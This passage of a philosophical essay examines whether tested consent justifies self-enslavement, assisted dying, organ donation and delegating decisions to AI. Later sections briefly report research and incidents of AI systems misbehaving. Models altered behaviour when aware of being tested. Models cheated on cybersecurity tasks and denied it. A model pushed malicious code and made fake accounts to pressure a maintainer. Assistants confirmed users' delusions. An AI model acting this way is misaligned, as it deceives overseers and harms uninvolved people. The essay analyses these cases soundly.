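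All 66 patients had found a doctor willing to go ahead, so the study does not show how often doctors disagree about requests in general. Lucente, Pietrini and Cristea's *Euthanasia and assisted suicide of patients with psychiatric disorders in the Netherlands* (2025) found disagreement in four of 36 published cases (11%) from 2021 to 2023. This does not show that disagreement has become rarer, because the committees now publish a much smaller share of psychiatric cases. Bosma and colleagues put the share at 14% for 2017 to 2022.

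Bosma and colleagues describe a case in which a psychiatrist judged a patient incompetent to request euthanasia, while a second consultant, who was not a psychiatrist, judged the patient competent. The doctor handling the request called this a difference in interpretation and ended the patient's life. The review committee found that he had been too closed to other doctors' views. The law had required him to consult an independent doctor but not to obtain that doctor's agreement, and the committee could criticise him only after the patient had died.

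Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) covers 22,535 requests for an assisted death that had an outcome in 2024. Of these, 16,499 led to an assisted death, 4,017 ended when the person died of another cause, and 692 were withdrawn. Practitioners found the other 1,327 people ineligible. They judged 425 incapable of making decisions about their health, but recorded only 45 requests as not voluntary. Practitioners can stop an assessment once a person fails one criterion, so some involuntary requests may be recorded only as failing another criterion.

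The figure of 45 is about one request in 500. The count would be low whether external pressure is rare among people who ask to die or practitioners seldom detect it. If a daughter has told her father for months that his care is ruining her, this may affect his answer when a doctor asks whether anyone has pressed him, even if she is not in the room.

### Living organ donors

In the United Kingdom, a surgeon may not remove a living donor's organ until the Human Tissue Authority, a public regulator, has approved the donation. According to its *2023/24 review*, the Authority must be satisfied that the donor has given valid consent, has not been coerced and will receive no reward. An independent assessor interviews the donor and recipient. The interview lets the donor speak freely to someone outside the transplant unit, according to the Authority's *HTA approves 77 living organ donations in January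 2026* (2026).

The authority can refuse a donation that fails these conditions, and the donor can change his mind. Under American guidance, hospitals should give donors enough time to reflect before and after the medical evaluation, and a confidential way to back out. A man who does not want to give his brother a kidney can decline without having to explain himself to the family.

The Human Tissue Authority's *2024/25 review* (2025) reports 1,115 approved donations in a year. The number of approvals alone is little evidence of how well donors are screened, but researchers have also studied regret. For *Anxiety, depression, and regret of donation in living kidney donors*, Holscher, Leanza and colleagues (2018) questioned 825 donors and found that 2.1% regretted donating.

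Other surveys have produced quite different figures. *Living Kidney Donation*, a 2024 review, cites a Swedish study in which fewer than 1% of donors reported regret and a German one in which 24% had some regret. The higher figure appears to come from *Adaptive Personality Traits and Psychosocial Correlates among Living Kidney Donors*, a 2017 survey that received 315 replies to 535 questionnaires. The survey counted everyone who did not report "no regrets at all" as having some regret, including people with slight doubts.

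If family pressure produced many unwilling donors, people who gave a kidney to a relative or friend might regret it more often than those who gave one to a stranger. A British study of 190 donors, cited in the 2024 review, found regrets among 7.5% of the first group and 3.7% of the second. These percentages represent only a few people, and Holscher and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups.

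Donors may also be reluctant to admit regret. *Psychological Impact of Living Kidney Donation*, a 2023 review of 23 studies with 2,732 donors, found very low rates of regret in questionnaires but more mixed feelings in long interviews. Some donors regretted their decision but still recommended donation, perhaps because they felt they ought to.

### Whether waiting changes decisions

A waiting period like the one Dworkin proposed for suicide protects people only if some of them use the time to change their minds. The Canadian figures offer indirect evidence about whether they do. Canadian law normally requires at least 90 days of assessment before an assisted death if the person's natural death is not reasonably foreseeable. In 2024, people in this group withdrew 116 of their 1,233 requests, or about 9%. People close to a natural death, for whom the law sets no such minimum, withdrew 402 of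 20,399, or about 2%.

The delay may explain only part of this difference. People close to death often die before they can reconsider, while those who may live for years have more time to try other treatments. Counts of withdrawals do not isolate the effect of waiting. To do that, researchers would have to compare similar people who faced different delays.

The reasons for withdrawing suggest that help and information matter as well as time. According to Health Canada, 315 of the people who withdrew had accepted another way to relieve their suffering, and 196 had decided against an assisted death after learning more about it, though practitioners could record several reasons for one person. A debtor who wanted to sell himself might likewise benefit more from three months of help with his debts than from three months of reflection alone.

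Some people who request an assisted death change their minds at the last moment. In Canada, 68 people withdrew immediately before the procedure, about four in every thousand who reached that point. *Last-Minute Recovery of a Psychiatric Patient Requesting Physician-Assisted Death* describes one patient who recovered just before an assisted death. Although a single case cannot show how often this happens, it shows that a request can last through a long process and still not be the person's final view.

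### No independent measure of voluntariness

Researchers can't check a test of consent against an independent measure, the way the makers of a breathalyser can check its readings against blood samples. Kupsch and colleagues note that it is difficult to define a "gold standard" for capacity tests, and report that developers often compare a new test with expert opinion or an established test. A test that matches the experts' judgements will repeat any mistake they share.

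When two assessors give opposite answers about the same patient, one of them must be wrong, provided that the patient has not changed between assessments. The 9% disagreement in the London study therefore implies an average error rate of at least 4.5%. The true rate could be much higher, because both interviewers may have been wrong about patients on whom they agreed. For example, if both were too quick to approve patients who accepted treatment, those errors would not show up as disagreements.

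Disagreement also does not show which assessor is wrong. The physicians in the 1997 study may have disagreed because some were too lenient or because others were too strict. Given Feinberg's ratio, the most important figure is how often a test would approve someone who had not really consented, and none of these studies measures that.

Regret is also a poor measure of whether someone consented freely. A donor may decide freely and regret it when his brother's body rejects the kidney, while a donor whose family bullied him may be glad years later that his brother is alive. After an assisted death, nobody can find out whether the patient would have regretted it. Withdrawal is also hard to interpret, since a person may withdraw because he has reconsidered or because his family disapproves. Health Canada lists lack of support from people important to the patient as a reason for withdrawal in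 55 cases.

The evidence therefore supports only part of Feinberg's premise. Trained assessors often agree, but their agreement can be poor in borderline cases, and nobody knows how often they are right. Feinberg could argue that this uncertainty is a reason to refuse slavery contracts. But the same uncertainty surrounds assisted dying, and Feinberg did not think the risk of mistakes justified a ban there.

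### Why the law screens some choices and bans others

Even when consent is genuine, a ban on assisted death can leave a patient in pain for months, and a ban on kidney donation can leave someone on dialysis. A ban on slavery contracts usually does the seller much less harm, though the father with the sick daughter has as strong a case for screening as a kidney donor.

The law also requires more than consent. In Canada, practitioners turned away 291 people at least partly because they had no serious and incurable illness. A healthy adult who wanted to die would fail this test however calm and well informed he was. A soft paternalist might defend the rule by saying that a healthy person's wish to die is rarely voluntary. But the rule gives him no chance to prove that his wish is voluntary, so it works either as a conclusive presumption, like Feinberg's, or as hard paternalism.

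British law is equally strict about selling organs. Suppose the benevolent volunteer offered to sell a kidney instead of his freedom and give all the money to medical research. The Human Tissue Authority could not approve the donation, even if the assessor was certain he had chosen freely. Selling a kidney is more like a slavery contract than giving one away is, and the law bans the sale instead of testing the seller's consent. Not every country takes this view. The 2024 review mentions compensated donors in Iran, among whom researchers have also found little regret.

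Governments that distrust the screening sometimes exclude a whole group. Canada has delayed assisted dying for people whose only condition is a mental illness until 17 March 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *Medical assistance in dying*. Quebec prohibited it for most mental disorders in 2023, and the Parliament of Canada reports that Alberta passed a bill in May 2026 to prohibit it where mental illness is the only condition. These exclusions are imperfect evidence for Feinberg's approach, because doctors also find it hard to tell whether a mental illness is incurable. In the Dutch cases from 2011 to 2014, doctors disagreed about futility more often than about competence.

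DutchNews' *Child psychiatrists urge pause on some euthanasia for under-25s* (2026) reports that Dutch child psychiatrists have called for a pause on some euthanasia for people under 25. Seven people in that age group received euthanasia for psychiatric suffering in 2025. Marcel Mennen, who chairs a foundation that supports psychiatric patients seeking euthanasia, called the proposal paternalistic and pointed out that a 22-year-old may already have suffered severely for ten years. The benevolent volunteer could make the same complaint about Feinberg's conclusive presumption.

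### Power that outlasts the test

Death is at least as final as slavery, so the severity and permanence of the loss cannot alone explain why the law tests consent to assisted dying but refuses to let people sell themselves into slavery. A more important difference is that a patient can withdraw until the doctor acts, and an organ donor until the anaesthetic takes effect. Officials test consent to an act that will happen only if the person still wants it. A slavery contract matters most when the slave no longer wants to obey, perhaps twenty years after the test. Even a perfect test at the time of sale could not show that he still consented when the contract was enforced.

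Advance requests for euthanasia are more like selling oneself into slavery, because an earlier decision can govern a person who can no longer make one. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, a Dutch study from June 2026, examined cases in which patients had written such requests. Of the seven patients who received euthanasia, three still had capacity, two had questionable capacity, and two had lost it. In two of the cases, people doubted whether the written request was valid, because the patient seemed to have signed it after losing capacity.

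When a patient has lost capacity, others have reason to consult her earlier decision because she cannot competently make a new one. A runaway slave is still competent and has decided to leave, so the state could enforce his contract only by using force against a competent adult's present refusal. In this respect, slavery differs in kind from assisted dying and organ donation, neither of which requires such force.

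Slavery differs only in degree from some other commitments the law enforces. A volunteer soldier who changes his mind after a few months may still have to serve for years, and the state can punish him if he deserts. His commanders' power over him is limited in scope and will end, whereas a master's is complete and permanent. If the state tested a slave's consent every year and released him if he refused, the agreement would come close to the renewable contracts that Ten was willing to enforce.

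## Whether tested consent could justify handing decisions to AI

Delegating to AI means giving an AI system authority to make or carry out decisions that a person or group would otherwise make. Someone who delegates part of his life this way gives up some control over his life, though usually far less than a slave does and for a much shorter time. Delegation ranges from asking an assistant to book a hotel to arrangements that nobody could undo in practice. If Feinberg is right that a competent adult may give up his future freedom, tested consent could in principle justify even the most extreme of these arrangements.

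### How far published work makes the comparison

The closest published comparison is in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, a short 2025 essay by the ethicist Brian Patrick Green. He imagines people who depend on AI for everything except their initial wants. He argues that having chosen this future would be no excuse, because the choice would not be voluntary in the sense of informed consent. Green thinks we have a duty, to ourselves as well as to them, to prevent people from selling themselves as slaves when they may not understand what they are doing.

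Green's argument from missing information has the form of soft paternalism, though he does not mention Mill or Feinberg. It does not settle what we owe to someone who realises what he is doing. Green also argues that a life without choices lacks dignity, however pleasant. That would be an objection even to an informed volunteer's choice, so a state that acted on it for the volunteer's own good would be practising hard paternalism.

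Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines people becoming "happy slaves" to an AI system that is far more intelligent than they are and acts in their best interests. They let it choose their dinner, their partner and their vote, until deciding for themselves would only bring worse results. Krook compares this to conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of someone who cannot.

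Krook holds that no reward can make up for losing autonomy, and recalls that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by claiming that their slaves were happy. That history is a good reason to distrust apparent contentment. But those slaves had never agreed to be enslaved, so this example does not settle whether a person may agree to give up his autonomy.

Other recent work covers related questions. *Positive Alignment* (2026) cites Mill and Dworkin on whether an AI system may resist a user's wishes for the sake of his long-term flourishing, which would be paternalism by AI. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, considers the reverse case, AI systems that willingly serve humans. None of these authors tests whether delegating decisions to AI meets Feinberg's standard of voluntariness. The comparison below therefore applies the theories of Feinberg, Dworkin and Ten to a subject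 outside the works that set out those theories.

### Three delegations under Feinberg's standard

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book her a hotel room that she can cancel until the day before. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, calls this kind of use algorithmic outsourcing and gives everyday examples such as searching, messaging and scheduling. A retired man goes further and lets a system pay his bills, invest his savings and arrange his carers without asking him each time. A gambler who has lost two inheritances goes further still. He gives a system control of everything he owns or will ever earn, and has the provider ensure that nobody can take back control.

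*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a formal reason for treating the gambler separately. It classes an AI agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over its behaviour, and holds that a full transfer without retained authority is no longer delegation. By that definition the gambler abdicates, the same word Mill uses for what the seller does with his liberty. The line is harder to draw in practice, because the retired man may keep the right to cancel for twenty years but by then may not know which accounts he has or how to run them.

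Feinberg's standard, which rises with the stakes, would ask for something like this in the three cases:

| | Hotel booking | Standing authority over money and care | Control that nobody can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The price and the deadline for cancelling | The limits of the authority, the main risks and who profits | All of that, how the system might change over decades, and safer ways to reach the same goal |
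| Pressure | Rarely a concern | A check that relatives or a care company have not pushed him into it | A thorough inquiry into debts, threats and despair |
| Competence | That of an ordinary adult | The ability to compare the system with a human agent | As high as any test can require |
| Reversibility | She can cancel | He can end the authority but may not recover lost money | None |
| Result | Allow | Allow after checks | Allow only if the choice is close to fully voluntary |

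The hotel booking passes easily. If the woman has overlooked a fee, a friend may tell her but may not take her phone away.

The retired man needs more protection, and the law already offers a model. In England and Wales, a person can give someone else a lasting power of attorney over his money or his care. An independent person must certify that the signer understands the document and is not being pressured to sign, and the signer can cancel it while he still has mental capacity. People often sign such documents so that the authority will continue after they lose capacity. If the attorney were an AI system, the man could not cancel its authority after losing capacity, unless he had named another person who could cancel it for him. Without such a person, his choice would have to meet a much higher standard.

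Acting without asking each time does not by itself make the system objectionable. An article from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, discusses brain implants that would act on a predicted event in the brain without first warning the patient, and notes that heart pacemakers and insulin pumps already work automatically. But a pacemaker has one narrow job, while a system managing a man's money and care has to keep judging what he would want.

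*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational agents should be fiduciaries, which would have to put a user's interests ahead of keeping him engaged. It considers the worry that such an agent would refuse to recommend a vape because vaping is unhealthy, and replies that a fiduciary should advise people and not act as a moral authority. The worry is greater when the system controls the retired man's money, because it could refuse to pay for his tobacco. His consent would cover that refusal only if he had asked for it, in which case the system would be carrying out his plan, as Odysseus's crew carried out his.

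Like Frederick's lazy servant, the gambler wants the arrangement because it will hold him when he changes his mind. Officials would have to check whether he is signing in shame after a bad night. They would also ask whether he knows he could put his money in an ordinary trust and understands that the system might manage it badly for decades.

If the gambler passes the test, a soft paternalist must let him go ahead. A legislator who still wants to stop him has to appeal to harm to other people, doubts about the test, or hard paternalism. Doubts about the test could justify refusing every applicant, as Feinberg suggested for slavery, but only while officials cannot reliably tell who is choosing freely.

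### Where Dworkin and Ten would decide differently

Dworkin's 1971 principle depends on how much freedom a person keeps, so even perfect consent would not justify an arrangement that left him nothing more to decide. The principle would allow the hotel booking, and it would allow the retired man's arrangement for as long as he could end it.

The gambler is a less obvious case for Dworkin. If the system only held his capital and paid him a monthly income, he might have far more choices at seventy than if he had kept control and lost everything. Dworkin's principle would then favour the arrangement, and a state might cite it to impose the same lock on gamblers who did not want one. Feinberg would allow that only if their gambling was not voluntary enough.

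On Ten's view, if the gambler asks for his money back after five years and a court upholds the provider's refusal, the court helps the provider harm someone who no longer consents. Ten might still enforce a lock that lasted six months and then came up for renewal. Feinberg would hold the gambler to his original decision if it was as voluntary as his later request.

Mill's remedy, refusing to enforce the contract, may not be enough here. It works for slavery because a slave can walk away once the courts stop helping his master, but a software lock holds without a court's help. If nobody can open the lock, a judge who declares the contract void doesn't help the gambler. Nor can a judge restore the retired man's knowledge of his own affairs. To get the result Ten wants, the state would have to make providers build in a way of handing control back. Ten's argument could support such a rule, because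 a provider who kept a customer's money from him would be acting against the customer's present will.

A system that always does what the retired man wants may still leave him subject to its provider's power. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues for applying republican liberty to AI. On the republican view, a person is unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over him, even if they never use it against him. A provider that can change the system overnight has some of this power, much as Sneddon's indulgent master does. The right to cancel reduces it if the man has a workable alternative.

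### What users notice

People cannot give informed consent to a loss they don't see. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgements are not authentically his, or his actions do not fit his values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

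The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. In a check against human raters, over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of the human rating.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirms delusions or supplies made-up information, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on health, and under 1% on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

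Some users put themselves in something like a slave's position by calling the assistant "Master", asking its permission for everyday decisions and telling it that it knew best. Part of this was role play, and Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself. They note that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority, and see a greater danger when people do so without informed consent or adequate safeguards. A follower of Feinberg could say much the same.

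The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words and showed signs of regret, for example after sending a former partner a message it had written. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which suggests that these users had not noticed that the beliefs were false. If an official had asked them whether they were happy with the assistant, they would probably have said yes.

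The study covers only one provider, Anthropic, which has since released newer models. It looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether people lose control over months of use. The low overall rates count against the claim that ordinary users generally don't know what they are doing. But the rates are higher in conversations about health and personal life, where someone granting standing authority would most need to understand it.

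### When the system influences the consent

A man deciding whether to give an AI system authority over his savings may well ask the system for advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep final approval. If the system misled him or played on his fears, that would count against his choice being voluntary. Influence alone does not make it less than voluntary, since patients can consent voluntarily to surgery even though their surgeon's advice influenced them.

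Developers have some incentive to build assistants that encourage dependence, because they train them partly on what people say they prefer. They often use a preference model, which predicts how people would rate a response. Sharma and colleagues tested one with 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generating 32 responses to each. Selecting the responses that the preference model favoured changed the share of disempowering answers little. Training of this kind might therefore not push an assistant towards making users dependent, but it would not reliably prevent it.

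A system can also influence people by being right. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* discusses Cass Sunstein's idea of a "Choice Engine", an AI system that corrects for a person's biases and steers him towards what it calculates he really wants. He can still choose any option, but the essay warns that the system would be right so often that overriding it would start to feel like pride.

This complicates Mill's argument that voluntarily staying in a position is some evidence that it suits a person. If the retired man keeps his system because it has managed his money well for five years, his choice is good evidence that it suits him. His choice is much weaker evidence if the system has also persuaded him that he could never manage alone, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether it has.

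A procedure for testing a person's consent to handing decisions to an AI could use an independent assessor, as British organ donation does, and keep the AI and its provider out of the interview. The assessor could not undo the effect of years of earlier conversations with the AI, just as she cannot undo the effect of a donor's upbringing.

### Conduct that nobody can guarantee

On Feinberg's theory, someone who knows that an AI system may behave unexpectedly can voluntarily accept that risk. But his acceptance may not be voluntary if he is mistaken about how large the risk is.

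*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. A common safeguard is to have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research behind that report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

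Good test results may also be a poor guide to later conduct if a model can tell it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, reviewers using tools that read the model's internal activity judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A customer who learns that the model behaved well in testing therefore can't tell how far to discount the result.

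Asking the model may not help either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

These tests were very different from paying a pensioner's bills, and human agents also behave better under inspection. A dishonest nephew with power of attorney can empty an account, but the law can punish him, and families have long experience of what relatives do with money. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI system managing someone's affairs for thirty years. The retired man can live with this uncertainty by starting with small sums and stopping if something goes wrong. The gambler does not have that option, so he would have to accept risks that even the developers cannot describe. Feinberg would still let him accept them if he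 fully understood how little anyone knows.

### When refusing costs too much

A person may understand a delegation well but agree to it only because everyone else has. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps. This would not require a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a hostile system, because ordinary incentives would favour replacing people. Sharma and colleagues add that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone.

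Imagine a freight broker who likes to set her own prices. Her rivals use AI systems that quote for every job within seconds, and she is losing customers. She studies an AI provider's contract, takes advice and delegates her pricing. Nobody has threatened or deceived her, and a court would have little reason to doubt that her signature was valid. Arneson's argument about unequal bargaining could apply if the provider were a monopoly and charged her whatever it liked, but it does not apply to competition as such.

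A broker who has handed her pricing to an AI may be free to cancel whenever she likes, yet be unable to stay in business if she does. Every broker in the town could pass Feinberg's test, and their choices together could still create a market in which no broker can set her own prices and survive. Testing one contract at a time would not reveal this. The brokers are in the position of the duellists, who might have welcomed a law that let all of them refuse. A rule requiring a person to approve large quotes could give the brokers what they want, and it would override a broker's judgement about her own good only if she preferred full delegation.

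How serious this obstacle is depends on how far the process goes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account, pointing out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The scenarios also describe a possible future for whole societies, and do not show that a particular person today has no real choice. For example, a broker whose customers value talking to her may lose nothing by refusing.

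### Explicit consent under Article 22

European law already treats consent as one ground for letting machines make important decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan is a typical case. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes the rule as a general ban with listed exceptions. The three exceptions are for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

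The regulation requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed. The company must be able to show that the person consented, and he must be able to withdraw consent as easily as he gave it. Even after he consents, he can give his view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

Article 22 is only a partial model for delegation. It mainly concerns decisions that an organisation makes about a person, whereas the retired man asks a system to make decisions for him. It also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may avoid it by giving an employee a real say in the result. It does not require anyone to assess the person's competence, or set a higher standard for a mortgage than for a store card, as Feinberg would.

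Article 22 is stricter than Feinberg in one respect. A customer can consent to automated decisions by the bank, but he cannot permanently give up his right to ask for human review, however carefully he has thought about it. Mill would similarly let a man obey a master but not bind himself for ever. If the purpose is to protect the customer from his own voluntary choice, this is hard paternalism. But the rule also limits what a powerful organisation may do to someone who now objects, which is closer to Ten's reason for releasing the slave.

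The European Commission has proposed loosening the rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. AK Europa objects that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, also objects that the proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The difference matters most to people who never complain, because under a ban a company needs a permitted ground before it automates a decision, even if nobody objects.

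The member states have been less enthusiastic. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations on 20 February, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise text dropped the proposed weakening of Article 22. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the package's two parts had diverged sharply. Negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on the AI part on 7 May, but Article 22 is in the data protection part.

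### Consent on behalf of other people

One person's consent cannot bind anyone else. The retired man may let a system invest his own savings, but if he is also treasurer of a village club, he needs the members' agreement before it invests the club's money. A doctor who hands her decisions to a system cannot consent for her patients.

Delegating decisions to AI may also harm people who had no part in the delegation. AISI (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which AI models under test took unauthorised actions against people unconnected with the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted. The maintainer had not agreed to any risk, so the harm principle would allow the state to intervene even if the testers had freely accepted the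 risks to themselves.

Feinberg's point that a slave cannot sign away his duties to others also applies here. A creditor who tells a system to recover his debts remains responsible for the threats he could have expected it to send. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research indicating that delegation can shift accountability and affect how ethically people behave. The creditor may feel less responsible for a threat he never read, which gives the state a reason to specify in advance who will be held responsible for it.

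Delegating political decisions raises the problem on a larger scale. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, examines an argument for replacing ordinary parliaments with single-issue legislatures. Slater contends that if the argument succeeded, it could also support using advanced AI in political decision-making. Yet even if such a system made better laws, not everyone who had to obey them would have consented to it.

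Feinberg uses a unanimous Canadian parliament voting to join the United States to represent a single person making up his mind, so the example does not show that a nation can consent to give up its power forever. A real vote to hand government permanently to an AI system would also bind citizens who voted against it and children not yet born. Soft paternalism cannot justify that, because it is a view about what people may do to themselves. A parliament that lets a system set traffic signals and can switch it off next year has a much stronger case, because the people who lost the vote can try again.

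### The case against a general ban

Most delegation to AI is unlike a slavery contract because it covers only part of a person's life, he can stop when he likes, and he usually gets something useful in return. A woman with poor eyesight who has a system read and answer her post may depend on it every day and still have more control over her affairs than when she relied on a neighbour. Sharma and colleagues likewise argue that someone who has lost the skill of navigating by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered, because he can still see the world accurately and act on his values.

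Banning all such arrangements to save adults from becoming dependent would be the kind of paternalism Mill opposed. His rules for selling poison suggest lighter measures for AI. A provider could be required to state plainly what its system may do without asking, as a label states what is in the bottle, and to record what the customer authorised.

Green's worry still applies despite this reply, because a person can become wholly dependent through a series of small conveniences, each of which he could have refused. The retired man might start by letting a system pay his electricity bill and end ten years later unable to name his bank. Every step would have passed Feinberg's test, and no official would have asked him about their combined effect. The state could address this without forbidding any of the steps, by requiring the provider to show him each year everything the system controls, ask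 whether he wants to continue, and keep his records in a form that another adviser could take over.
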